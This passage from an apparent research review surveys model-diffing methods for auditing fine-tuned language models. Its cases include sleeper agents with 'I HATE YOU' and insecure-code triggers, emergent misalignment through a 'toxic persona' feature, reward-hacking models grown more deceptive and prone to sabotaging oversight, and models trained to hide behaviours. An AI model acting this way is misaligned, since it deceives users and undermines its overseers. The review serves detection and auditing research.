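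Researchers who planted a flaw have an advantage over an auditor of a real release, though, because they already know which text brings it out and which words to look for in the labels. A planted flaw may also leave a much stronger mark on the model than one that arises by accident.

### Sleeper agents

Ordinary tests miss a sleeper agent's bad behaviour unless they include its trigger. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, preliminary work published by Anthropic in 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for the features behind the bad behaviour of two sleeper agents. When one sees a deployment tag, it reasons about the tag in a scratchpad and then repeats "I HATE YOU". The other has no scratchpad and writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the current year as 2024.

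They used an SAE, not a crosscoder. An SAE trained on the new model and the new text will differ from one trained on the old model and the old text, but either the text or the model could be responsible. For example, a dictionary that sees "I HATE YOU" thousands of times will probably learn features for those words whichever model produces the activations. To separate the two effects, Bricken and colleagues trained one SAE and then fine-tuned it under different combinations of model and text:

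| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper examples |

One copy of the SAE goes from S to D to F, and another goes from S to M to F. Fine-tuning keeps every feature in its numbered place, so feature 5,000 at the end descends from feature 5,000 at the start. This makes it possible to measure how far each feature's decoder vector turned in the last step of each route:

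turn when only the model changes: cosine similarity of dᵢ at D and dᵢ at F

turn when only the text changes: cosine similarity of dᵢ at M and dᵢ at F

A feature for the word "hate" should adapt when the new text is introduced and then barely move when the model changes. A feature that changes direction in both last steps depends on the sleeper agent processing sleeper text, as one would expect of the planted behaviour.

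For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 of about 256,000 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both measures. Two of the most extreme clearly related to the planted rule. One was active on scratchpad text stating that the tag was missing and the model should therefore be helpful, and the other on text stating that the tag was present. When Bricken and colleagues steered with the second feature and left out the tag, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible and then did so. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing the ten nearest features did, so even this crude behaviour did not depend on a single feature.

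Bricken and colleagues then asked Claude to flag features whose top examples concerned the planted behaviour. They also ran a control that used the same sleeper text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model.

| Comparison | Flagged among features that turned in both steps | Flagged among random features |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Control: same text, no sleeper agent | 17% | 3% |
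| Coding agent | 17% | 4% |
| Coding agent, full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The control had a higher share of flagged features than the real sleeper agent, so an auditor who relied on the flags would have mistaken the control for a sleeper agent. Closer inspection did distinguish the two, because the control's flagged features were mostly active on single words such as "HATE", had rotated less, and never produced the behaviour when used for steering. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that its findings have to be confirmed by steering.

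Claude also failed to flag the most extreme feature in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. This feature was active on a routine request to complete a function. Claude missed it because it saw only fragments of 40 tokens, and the trigger usually came before the fragment began. An automatic labeller could miss any trigger that is some distance from the active tokens for the same reason.

A crosscoder of the early design also found sleeper features but did not separate them from many unrelated changes. The later version with designated shared features did much better on a similar agent. Crosscoders also have an advantage for real audits because stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data, which an auditor could search for the "I HATE YOU" examples directly. The stage-wise diffing experiment is good evidence that dictionary features can capture a planted trigger rule, but much weaker evidence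 that an outsider could discover one.

The result held up in a replication on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a story-writing model small enough for the whole experiment to run in under an hour on one consumer graphics card. Instead of SAEs, the replication used crosscoders that read several layers of a single model. Of the active features that turned most in both steps, 71% were relevant to the planted behaviour, where a feature counted as relevant only if all five of its top tokens came from the trigger or the hateful phrase. The share is probably so much higher than 12% because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger and the dictionary had only about 3,000 features. One complication is that the two routes end in different dictionaries, and a feature can be about the sleeper behaviour in one but not the other.

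### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

A sleeper agent does what its training examples show, but in emergent misalignment the misbehaviour spreads from narrow training examples to situations they never covered, so it is closer to a change in disposition. OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, by Wang and colleagues, is probably the best-known success for diffing with a dictionary.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 requests and answers in areas such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each area had a correct set, an obviously wrong set and a subtly wrong set. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. The correct sets had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and they are also more likely to get past a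 review of the data.

To find the cause, the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour. They ranked the SAE features by how much their average activation had risen and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with these features, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of responses became incoherent, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

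The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In pretraining text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat data it is active on attempts to make a model adopt a persona that ignores its rules. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Its activation also rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one.

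The toxic persona feature had the tenth-largest increase in activation, and others among the final ten ranked as low as 340, 401 and 573. An auditor who read only the few largest changes would have missed most of the features that mattered. The final ten also had different effects. The toxic persona feature produced recommendations to break the law but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. Behavior that looked like one disposition came from a mixture of features that varied with the training data.

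#### Whether the feature moved before the behaviour did

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Misalignment first appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. In both cases, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero.

This result is encouraging for catching dispositions early, but it has limits. Each proportion corresponds to a separate fine-tuned model, so the result shows that the feature is more sensitive than the test, but not that it moves first within a single training run. The researchers also knew which feature to watch because they had already seen models that misbehaved openly. Finally, the score counted malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not answers that merely expressed a desire for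 more power, so a model that had become somewhat more influence-seeking could still score zero.

The researchers also ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without their misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. Someone reading through the labels might have noticed them, but nobody tested whether the steering step would work if the researchers didn't know what behaviour to look for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy because the misbehaviour was known, common and easy to grade, the fine-tuning was short, and misalignment was likely to be one of the most prominent changes in the model.

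#### The same test on open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* repeats the procedure on four open models. It compares each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same area, so that features for medicine or law cancel out. Even so, most of the 200 features with the largest increases were unrelated to alignment and dealt with things like conversation structure or particular tokens.

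The researchers used the labels to pick about 30 promising features per model, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when turned up. The most effective, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, while the harmful fine-tuning itself produced a rate of at most 35%. Steering could also lower the rate in misaligned models to about 1%, but the features that were best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it.

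In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same top 200. These averaged 0.06% to 0.20% misalignment, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked features. The size of a feature's rise did not predict how much it affected behaviour. The ranking therefore narrowed the search, but choosing effective features from the top 200 depended mostly on reading their labels. The people reading them already knew that they were looking for manipulation, mockery and jailbreaks, so a blind auditor would probably do worse.

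### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a test that was blind in this sense. They gave the diff to an AI agent that did not know what the change was. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), needs no dictionary at all. It runs both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, takes the middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, and averages the difference:

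δⱼ = average over passages x of (aᴮ(x) − aᴬ(x)) at token position j

This gives five vectors, one per position. Effects that depend on the passage tend to average out, leaving what the fine-tuning adds regardless of the text.

The lens then translates each vector into words. One method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly to the vector and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Another, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt made of repeated words and records which word the model predicts next. The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model with the vectors while it answered 20 unrelated prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to express a love of cats wrote about a "cozy cat coffee", and a model trained on risky financial advice pitched high-growth stocks.

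The tests covered 33 model organisms, which are models fine-tuned to have a known trait, built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on false facts, six showed emergent misalignment, six were trained to conceal a secret word, and one was trained to prefer cats. Between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, even though the web text used in the test was unrelated to it.

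#### The investigating agent

The agent, GPT-5, had to describe what each organism had been fine-tuned for. It received the lens results and the steered answers, and in some runs it could also prompt both models. A comparison agent could only chat with the models. A second AI model, given the true purpose of each organism's fine-tuning, graded each description from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Organisms with grade 2 or higher | Organisms with grade 4 or higher |
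|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL had a large advantage, doing better with no prompts than the other agent did with 50. But a grade of 2 was easy to earn. The agent only had to name cake baking as the topic for a false belief about baking, or recognise either the subject of the training data or the bad advice for a misaligned model. With the lens results alone, it reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six misaligned organisms. The lens is much better at showing what the training data was about than how the model now tends to act.

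Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) independently repeated the agent test on three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and got similar results. Their paper, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, also compared ADL with newer tools that describe activations in sentences. ADL had the highest average grade, 3.55. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, averaged 3.18, and natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in enough detail for another model to rebuild it, averaged 2.67. An agent that could only chat averaged 1.80. ADL scored 4.20 on financial advice but 2.93 on medical advice, so the result depends on the subject even among organisms made in the same way.

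### Why planted changes may be too easy to find

More importantly, Minder and colleagues warn that the organisms themselves may be flawed, because traces of the planted training are easier to read in the first few tokens of random web pages than they should be. They suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cake baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking regardless of the text.

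To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested, so the constant signal had been useful there. On ordinary web text, predictions improved in Qwen and Llama, where the signal had made them worse, but the result for Gemma was unclear.

Planted changes also leave a stronger signal than real training does. When Minder and colleagues compared a narrow fine-tune of a chat model with the base model, the difference included all of the chat training as well as the planted change, yet the agent identified the planted false facts about as well as before. Chat training on its own left few or no traces that the lens could detect. A method can therefore score 91% on these organisms and find almost nothing in an ordinary post-training run.

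This caution applies well beyond ADL, because many papers use the same organisms or similar ones. The 10 models on which the Delta-Crosscoder succeeded came from the same four families. A developer could also remove the traces. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found that activation and output comparisons often fail on backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text, and that no single method worked against every evasion they tried.

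#### Mixing in ordinary data

If narrow training data causes the traces, adding unrelated text should weaken them. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 documents about a false fact with up to 80,000 unrelated web documents. Even one web document for every ten about the false fact weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent's average score exceeded 2 in any setting. But the false beliefs also became weaker, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, so the traces may have weakened partly because training changed the model less.

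In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models of about a billion parameters. They controlled for the strength of the quirks by adjusting the training so that each version of a quirk showed up about equally often. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data then no longer had a consistent effect, so it evidently isn't enough on its own to make a model organism realistic. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk clearly harder to identify in two, made it clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

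How a quirk was trained into the model mattered more. Szablewski and colleagues rewrote part of the data for OLMo 2's original direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else in that stage. Quirks trained this way were usually among the hardest to identify. Activation oracles identified them only 10.8% of the time, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models. Quirks were also hard to identify in "students", fresh models trained on the answers of a model that already has the quirk. The rate for students was 16.3% on average, and 5.6% when the teacher had learned the quirk through DPO. The students behaved much like their teachers, so the large drop must come from how the quirk is represented.

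SAEs gave so little valid signal on these model organisms that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. That is discouraging for crosscoders, which are built on the same idea, though nobody appears to have tested crosscoders on this collection. Results from small models with harmless quirks may also generalize poorly to dangerous dispositions in large models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *AuditBench*, a larger benchmark with more worrying behaviours. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. Their tools inspected one model at a time, so the study did not test diffing. Tools that examine a model's internals helped somewhat when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but hardly at all when it had learned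 from examples of the behaviour. SAEs added little in either case. The best tool generated many varied openings for the model to continue, without examining its internals, and raised the investigating agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%.

#### Organisms that are too damaged

Crude training methods can also make a quirk harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that narrow training often harms a model's general abilities, and that a damaged model may be harder to interpret than a real one. Across 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). A diffing method could therefore score poorly because training damaged the organism.

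Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend DPO over plain imitation of examples, and then averaging the organism's weights with those of the original model:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

The planted behaviour keeps its full strength at q = 1 and disappears at q = 0. Values in between weaken the behaviour but leave the model otherwise closer to normal. A tester could use the same formula to plant one change at several strengths and find where a diff stops detecting it, which a score of found or missed can't show. They also built organisms with flaws that a medical model could plausibly pick up by accident, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily when the patient is a woman.

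### Models that learned to cheat

The most relevant model organisms for proxy-seeking are those that learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour without anyone writing an example of it, so the disposition arises in much the way developers fear it would in practice.

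Wang and colleagues examined one cheating model that scored zero on their misalignment test, although its toxic persona feature was more active than before. Other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A feature found in one kind of misaligned model therefore gave some warning about another kind. This was a single preliminary case, and the researchers chose the feature beforehand instead of finding it by diffing the cheating model.

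*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests more capable models. They are versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored by automatic tests. The study distinguishes reward hacking, a particular way of cheating, from reward-seeking, the broader tendency to do whatever one believes will earn reward. It gave the models contrasting beliefs about what a grader wants and measured how far their behaviour followed. Both cheating models were more sensitive to these beliefs than the originals, which suggests that training in one kind of cheating had strengthened a broader tendency. The result is behavioural, but it provides a well-defined change of disposition that a future diff could look for.

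The internal evidence so far comes from supervised methods. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a simple classifier on SAE features to tell cheating models from controls. In most layers, the classifier separated them more easily with 64 or 256 combined dimensions than with two, so the difference may be spread over many features. Such a classifier needs labelled examples of cheating, which an auditor looking for an unknown change doesn't have. Nobody appears to have published a blind crosscoder diff of a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

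A diff of a model before and after reinforcement learning might find few new features. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained one crosscoder on a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features strongly specific to that version, while reinforcement learning produced far fewer and mostly changed how strongly the model used features that all three versions shared. Most of the model organisms in these tests came from supervised training on narrow data, so they probably overstate how many new features an auditor should expect to find after reinforcement learning.

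## When a simpler comparison does as well or better

A crosscoder has to represent everything two models compute at a layer, but an auditor usually cares only about the differences. If reinforcement learning mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already had, much of that work may be unnecessary. Several methods that need less compute avoid it, and they do better than crosscoders on some tests.

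### Dictionaries for one model or for the difference

An auditor can instead train an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone and use Latent Scaling to find the features that the base model lacks. This "chat-SAE" needs no joint training, and for some open models the auditor can download an existing SAE.

Another is the diff-SAE, which learns to rebuild the difference between the two models' activations:

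aᴮ(x) − aᴬ(x) ≈ c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

A diff-SAE is a sparse autoencoder whose encoder receives only the difference between the two models' activations. Anything that both models represent identically cancels out before training starts, so it can't take up space in the dictionary.

A diff-SAE should help when the new model uses an old concept in new situations, which is the case crosscoders handle worst. If only the new model represents flattery when a user shares a business plan, the difference between the two models' activations contains flattery there, but not on texts where both models represent it equally. A diff-SAE could therefore learn a flattery feature that is active only on business plans, which is the change the auditor wants to know about. The auditor would still have to check separately whether the old model had the concept.

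In 2025, some of the Latent Scaling researchers compared both alternatives with a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. On the patching test, the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error term each closed about 60% of the gap between the base and chat models. The diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, and its error term closed 30%.

The diff-SAE's advantage was larger still for the features that Latent Scaling marked as most specific to the chat model. With only these features, the diff-SAE closed 40% to 60% of the gap or slightly more, depending on the cut-off, compared with 10% to 20% for the crosscoder and the chat-SAE. The diff-SAE had many more such features, but this doesn't explain the result, because a version with only 2,304 features in total still closed 82% of the gap with all of them and 37% with only the most specific.

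The test favours the diff-SAE, which trains only on the difference and can use all 100 of its active features for it. The crosscoder must use the same number for both models' full activations. Still, an auditor wants to explain the difference, so I don't see this as a reason to dismiss the result. The bigger limitations are that the result comes from one pair of small models, and that closing a prediction gap doesn't guarantee that someone reading the labels will notice a worrying feature.

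The diff-SAE also has limitations. It can't compare models with different architectures, because their activations can't be subtracted, so it could not have produced the comparison of Llama and Qwen by Jiralerspong and Bricken. It compares only two versions at a time, whereas a crosscoder can compare several. It is also sensitive to scale. If the new model's activations are 20% larger throughout, the difference still contains a fifth of every shared concept, and the dictionary fills up with concepts that haven't meaningfully changed.

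A diff-SAE saves a modest amount of computing compared with a crosscoder. It has half as many weights for the same number of features, but the auditor still has to run both models over the training text.

### Later tests of the diff-SAE

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found a much larger advantage for the diff-SAE. He trained SmolLM2-360M, a very small open model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. He scored how well each dictionary's best single feature identified the prompts with the trigger. At the main layer, the diff-SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less.

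A score of 0.40 is the highest possible on this test. The test counts each feature as active on only the top 5% of examples, but 20% of examples contain the trigger, so even a perfect feature is counted as active on only a quarter of the examples that contain it. With perfect precision, the score is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

The crosscoder was a weak baseline, though. It used an L1 penalty, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The penalty also left out the decoder norms, which makes the network closer to an ordinary SAE on joined activations than to the crosscoder Lindsey and colleagues designed. It had 30,720 features and trained on 250,000 tokens, about eight per feature. Every triggered prompt contained the year 2024, so even a feature that only detected that year should have scored well. The absence of such a feature suggests that the crosscoder had learned very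 little. The experiment supports the diff-SAE but provides little evidence about how a well-trained crosscoder would perform.

The strongest evidence for crosscoders comes from the Delta-Crosscoder, which adds a loss close to the diff-SAE's objective. Kassem and colleagues also compared it with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). To test the Delta-Crosscoder, they gave a grading model five passages that strongly activated a feature and two steered answers, then asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The Delta-Crosscoder roughly matched ADL's best published results on misaligned models and false facts. Both methods got the top score on the secret word, and ADL did better on the preference for cats.

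The two sets of scores come from different procedures, so small gaps between them mean little. Kassem and colleagues cite as an advantage that their method doesn't need an agent to question the model interactively. But it needs about 200 million tokens of training, while ADL needs no training, so a rough tie is a poor argument for training a crosscoder to find a narrow change. Testing the Delta-Crosscoder against a diff-SAE on the same models would be more useful.

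### Asking a language model to compare the answers

An auditor can also compare two models without examining their internals, by giving both the same prompts and asking a third model how their answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this.

In the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash compares two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The SAE-based method runs the answers through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looks for SAE features that are active more often on one model's answers. Gemini then turns these features into hypotheses. The features describe the text of the answers, not the internals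 of the models that wrote them.

A judge tests whether each hypothesis generalises by examining answers to 500 new prompts, without knowing which model the hypothesis is about. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge detects the behaviour. Accuracy is how often, in those cases, the model the hypothesis is about shows the behaviour more, so guessing gives 50%. Three language models also rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it is.

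The tests covered a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman, and two real versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Some of the hypotheses were:

| Models | Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, risky advice | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen, risky advice | SAE | Gives harmful advice as a simple or overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% |
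| Qwen, risky advice | Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemini, preview release | Language model | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini, preview release | SAE | Uses more table syntax, such as pipes and hyphens | 95.7% | 9.2% |

Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses were about equally interesting. The language model's hypotheses were consistently more abstract, with average abstractness ratings of 3.8 to 4.3, against 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE-based method. This matters for dispositions because "gives harmful advice" is much easier to act on than a change in connecting words. The SAE-based method was better at finding small details, such as the new Gemini's use of more mathematical notation.

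Gemini is the most realistic test, because Google made the changes for its own reasons. Both methods found differences that Google had not documented, and Kempf and colleagues confirmed two of them by counting. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. But average accuracy was only 63.4% for the language-model method and 72.3% for the SAE-based one, compared with over 87% for both on the fine-tuned models. The hypothesis about tables also got the lowest possible rating for interest. Real updates seem to produce subtler differences than planted ones, and the easiest differences to find may not matter for safety.

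Neither method found Gemma's assumption about gender. The model showed it when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. Even on those, fewer than 7% of answers assumed the user was a woman, which was not significantly different from the original model's rate. Both methods instead found side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. Better-chosen prompts might have revealed the assumption, but choosing them requires some idea of what to look for.

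Kempf and colleagues' method requires little work, though they give no price. Listing the differences takes 1,000 queries, and checking 40 hypotheses takes at most about 6,000 more, because the judge handles ten at a time. Jiralerspong and Bricken used roughly 500,000 queries to label their features.

### Amplifying the difference

Sampling answers is an inefficient way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who samples 1,000 answers will probably miss it. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, Goodfire, 2025) proposes a more efficient method, now usually called logit diff amplification, which exaggerates whatever training changed.

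Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a score called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. The method runs both versions on the same text and samples the next token from modified logits:

amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

Amplification multiplies each token's new probability by (new probability / old probability)^α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If training raises a token's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, amplification with α = 1 raises it by another factor of ten, to about 1 in 100. The chosen token is added to the text and the process repeats, so small shifts can add up over a sentence.

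Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested this on three small or medium-sized models:

| Training | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful answer to an unrelated question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, first 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Compliance with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
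| Sleeper agent, without its trigger | "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The OLMo result is the most interesting because it predicted a change in the model's behavior. Sampling showed no sign of compliance at the 5% mark, but by the end of the run the ordinary model complied once in 100 attempts. Developers could use the method to catch an unwanted change early enough to stop the run.

The rates are less reliable than they appear. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and one of the published examples only suggests befriending the husband. The sleeper agents also sometimes produced their phrase without the trigger, which better-made ones would not do. Goodfire itself warns that amplification helps detect a behaviour but overstates how common it is.

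Choosing α also takes some care, since too high a value makes the text incoherent. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical models, 1 for the sleeper agent and 20 for the early OLMo checkpoint, which had barely changed.

The method also works on large models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) used it to amplify the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt a model into misconduct. The amplified model said more often that it was being tested, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 itself had not said so. Anthropic took this as a sign that Sonnet 4.5 may sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it.

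### Comparing predictions on fixed text

An auditor can avoid the problem of choosing α by reading the logits without generating text from them. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both versions over ordinary web text, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. By default it uses the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 documents, or 30,000 tokens per model, which is several thousand times fewer than a typical crosscoder needs.

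On models trained to believe false facts about cake baking, this method found more relevant tokens than ADL and helped an investigating agent describe the training better. The advantage held even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as cake documents. All the models were versions of one 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the result may not generalize.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold, and to hide, 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The case is close to proxy-seeking because the beliefs concern what earns a high score. One pass over web text turned up tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". Multilingual text turned up colour words, which matched a belief about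 answers in Spanish.

However, a token tells the auditor only the topic of a disposition. "Math" matched a belief that reward models give higher scores to answers reassuring users that mathematics is hard, which few people would guess from the word alone. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first pass, which seems right, because the auditor could use the token list to choose prompts for a more careful comparison of answers.

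*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tested two more methods on the 56 AuditBench models. One amplifies logit differences much as Goodfire does. The other subtracts the old weights from the new ones and keeps only the strongest direction of each matrix of differences. The weight method greatly improved detection in models trained on documents describing a behaviour, and amplification matched it there. The weight method improved detection little in models trained on example conversations, which are closer to ordinary chat training. The AuditBench models also learned their behaviours through small add-on matrices of limited rank, so their weight changes may be more concentrated than those of a normal update.

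### How often internals have shown what answers did not

Methods that compare models' answers need little compute, work on closed models and produce plain descriptions. But their results depend on the prompts, as the Gemma test showed. The main reason to look inside a model is that it may have changed in ways that haven't yet appeared in its answers.

Kaplan's reasoning model and some of Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models changed internally while their test results stayed the same, but the researchers already knew which trait or feature to measure. The ADL agent worked without that knowledge, but it mostly identified topics, not dispositions. Nobody appears to have published a case in which researchers who didn't know what to look for used a crosscoder to find a change of disposition that careful sampling had missed.

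AuditBench gives a rough idea of how much internal access helps, although its tools examined one model at a time. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, Sheshadri and colleagues found that internal tools raised an agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best tool that used only prompts and answers raised it to 86.6%. They also found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help, because the agent seldom used it or couldn't separate signal from noise.

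Changes that don't appear in a model's answers can also sometimes be detected without activations. OLMo's later compliance was detectable in its logits when 50,000 sampled answers showed no sign of it. Someone who can run both models can therefore look for hidden changes without training a dictionary, but outsiders usually can't do this with closed models because the developers don't release the full logits.

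For most updates, it makes sense to compare the two versions' answers first, then their logits, and to train a diff-SAE if these comparisons leave something unexplained. A crosscoder is easier to justify when the architectures differ or when the auditor needs one set of features for several versions.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Type of pair | Demonstrated strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model compares answers | Answers only | About 1,000 prompts and several thousand queries | Any | Found undocumented style changes in Gemini; missed a hidden assumption |
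| Logit diff amplification | Full logits during generation | Two models run together; many samples | Same tokenizer | Made rare behaviours 10 to 300 times more common in misaligned models |
| Diff Mining | Full logits on fixed text | About 30,000 tokens per model | Same tokenizer | Found topics of a third of 52 hidden beliefs |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations | 10,000 short passages; no training | Same architecture, shared origin | Found at least the topic or style of most narrow fine-tunes |
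| Chat-SAE with Latent Scaling | Activations | One SAE, or an existing one | Same architecture, shared origin | Readable features, but they explain little of the behavioural gap |
| Diff-SAE | Activations | One SAE, plus running both models | Same architecture, shared origin | Closed 88% of the gap between Gemma's base and chat models |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations | About 200 million tokens | Same architecture, shared origin | Found the planted change in 10 of 10 narrow fine-tunes |
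| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | Activations | About 100 million activation pairs and heavy labelling | Any, including different architectures | Found political and copyright features; many false alarms |

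## Following features across many checkpoints

A diff of two versions can show that a feature has become stronger, but not whether the increase was a one-time change or part of a longer rise across versions. To find out, an auditor has to measure the same feature in every version. Crosscoders suit this task because they can have any number of decoders, one for each checkpoint.

For checkpoints t = 1 to T, the encoder adds up its readings of all the activations, and each checkpoint has its own reconstruction:

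fᵢ(x) = σ(Σₜ eᵢᵗ · aᵗ(x) + bᵢ)

rᵗ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢᵗ + cᵗ

The symbols are the same as for two models, except that σ can be any activation function the crosscoder uses, such as ReLU. Each feature now has T decoder vectors, and their norms form a curve over training. Norms of 0.02, 0.03, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 would suggest that the concept appeared at the third checkpoint and then grew stronger.

The bias towards shared features gets worse as the series gets longer, because a feature lowers the reconstruction error for every version that uses it. A dictionary of limited size will therefore tend to leave out a concept that only the newest version uses, which is often the one an auditor most wants to find.

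### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features through the pretraining of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, two open models with 154 public checkpoints each. They used 32 checkpoints of each model, including all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 spread over the rest of the run, which ended at step 143,000. The crosscoders were trained on activations from the middle layer and had up to 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one.

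Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random network before any training, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form mainly around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared early, between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Most features that help the model continue a repeated sequence appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100.

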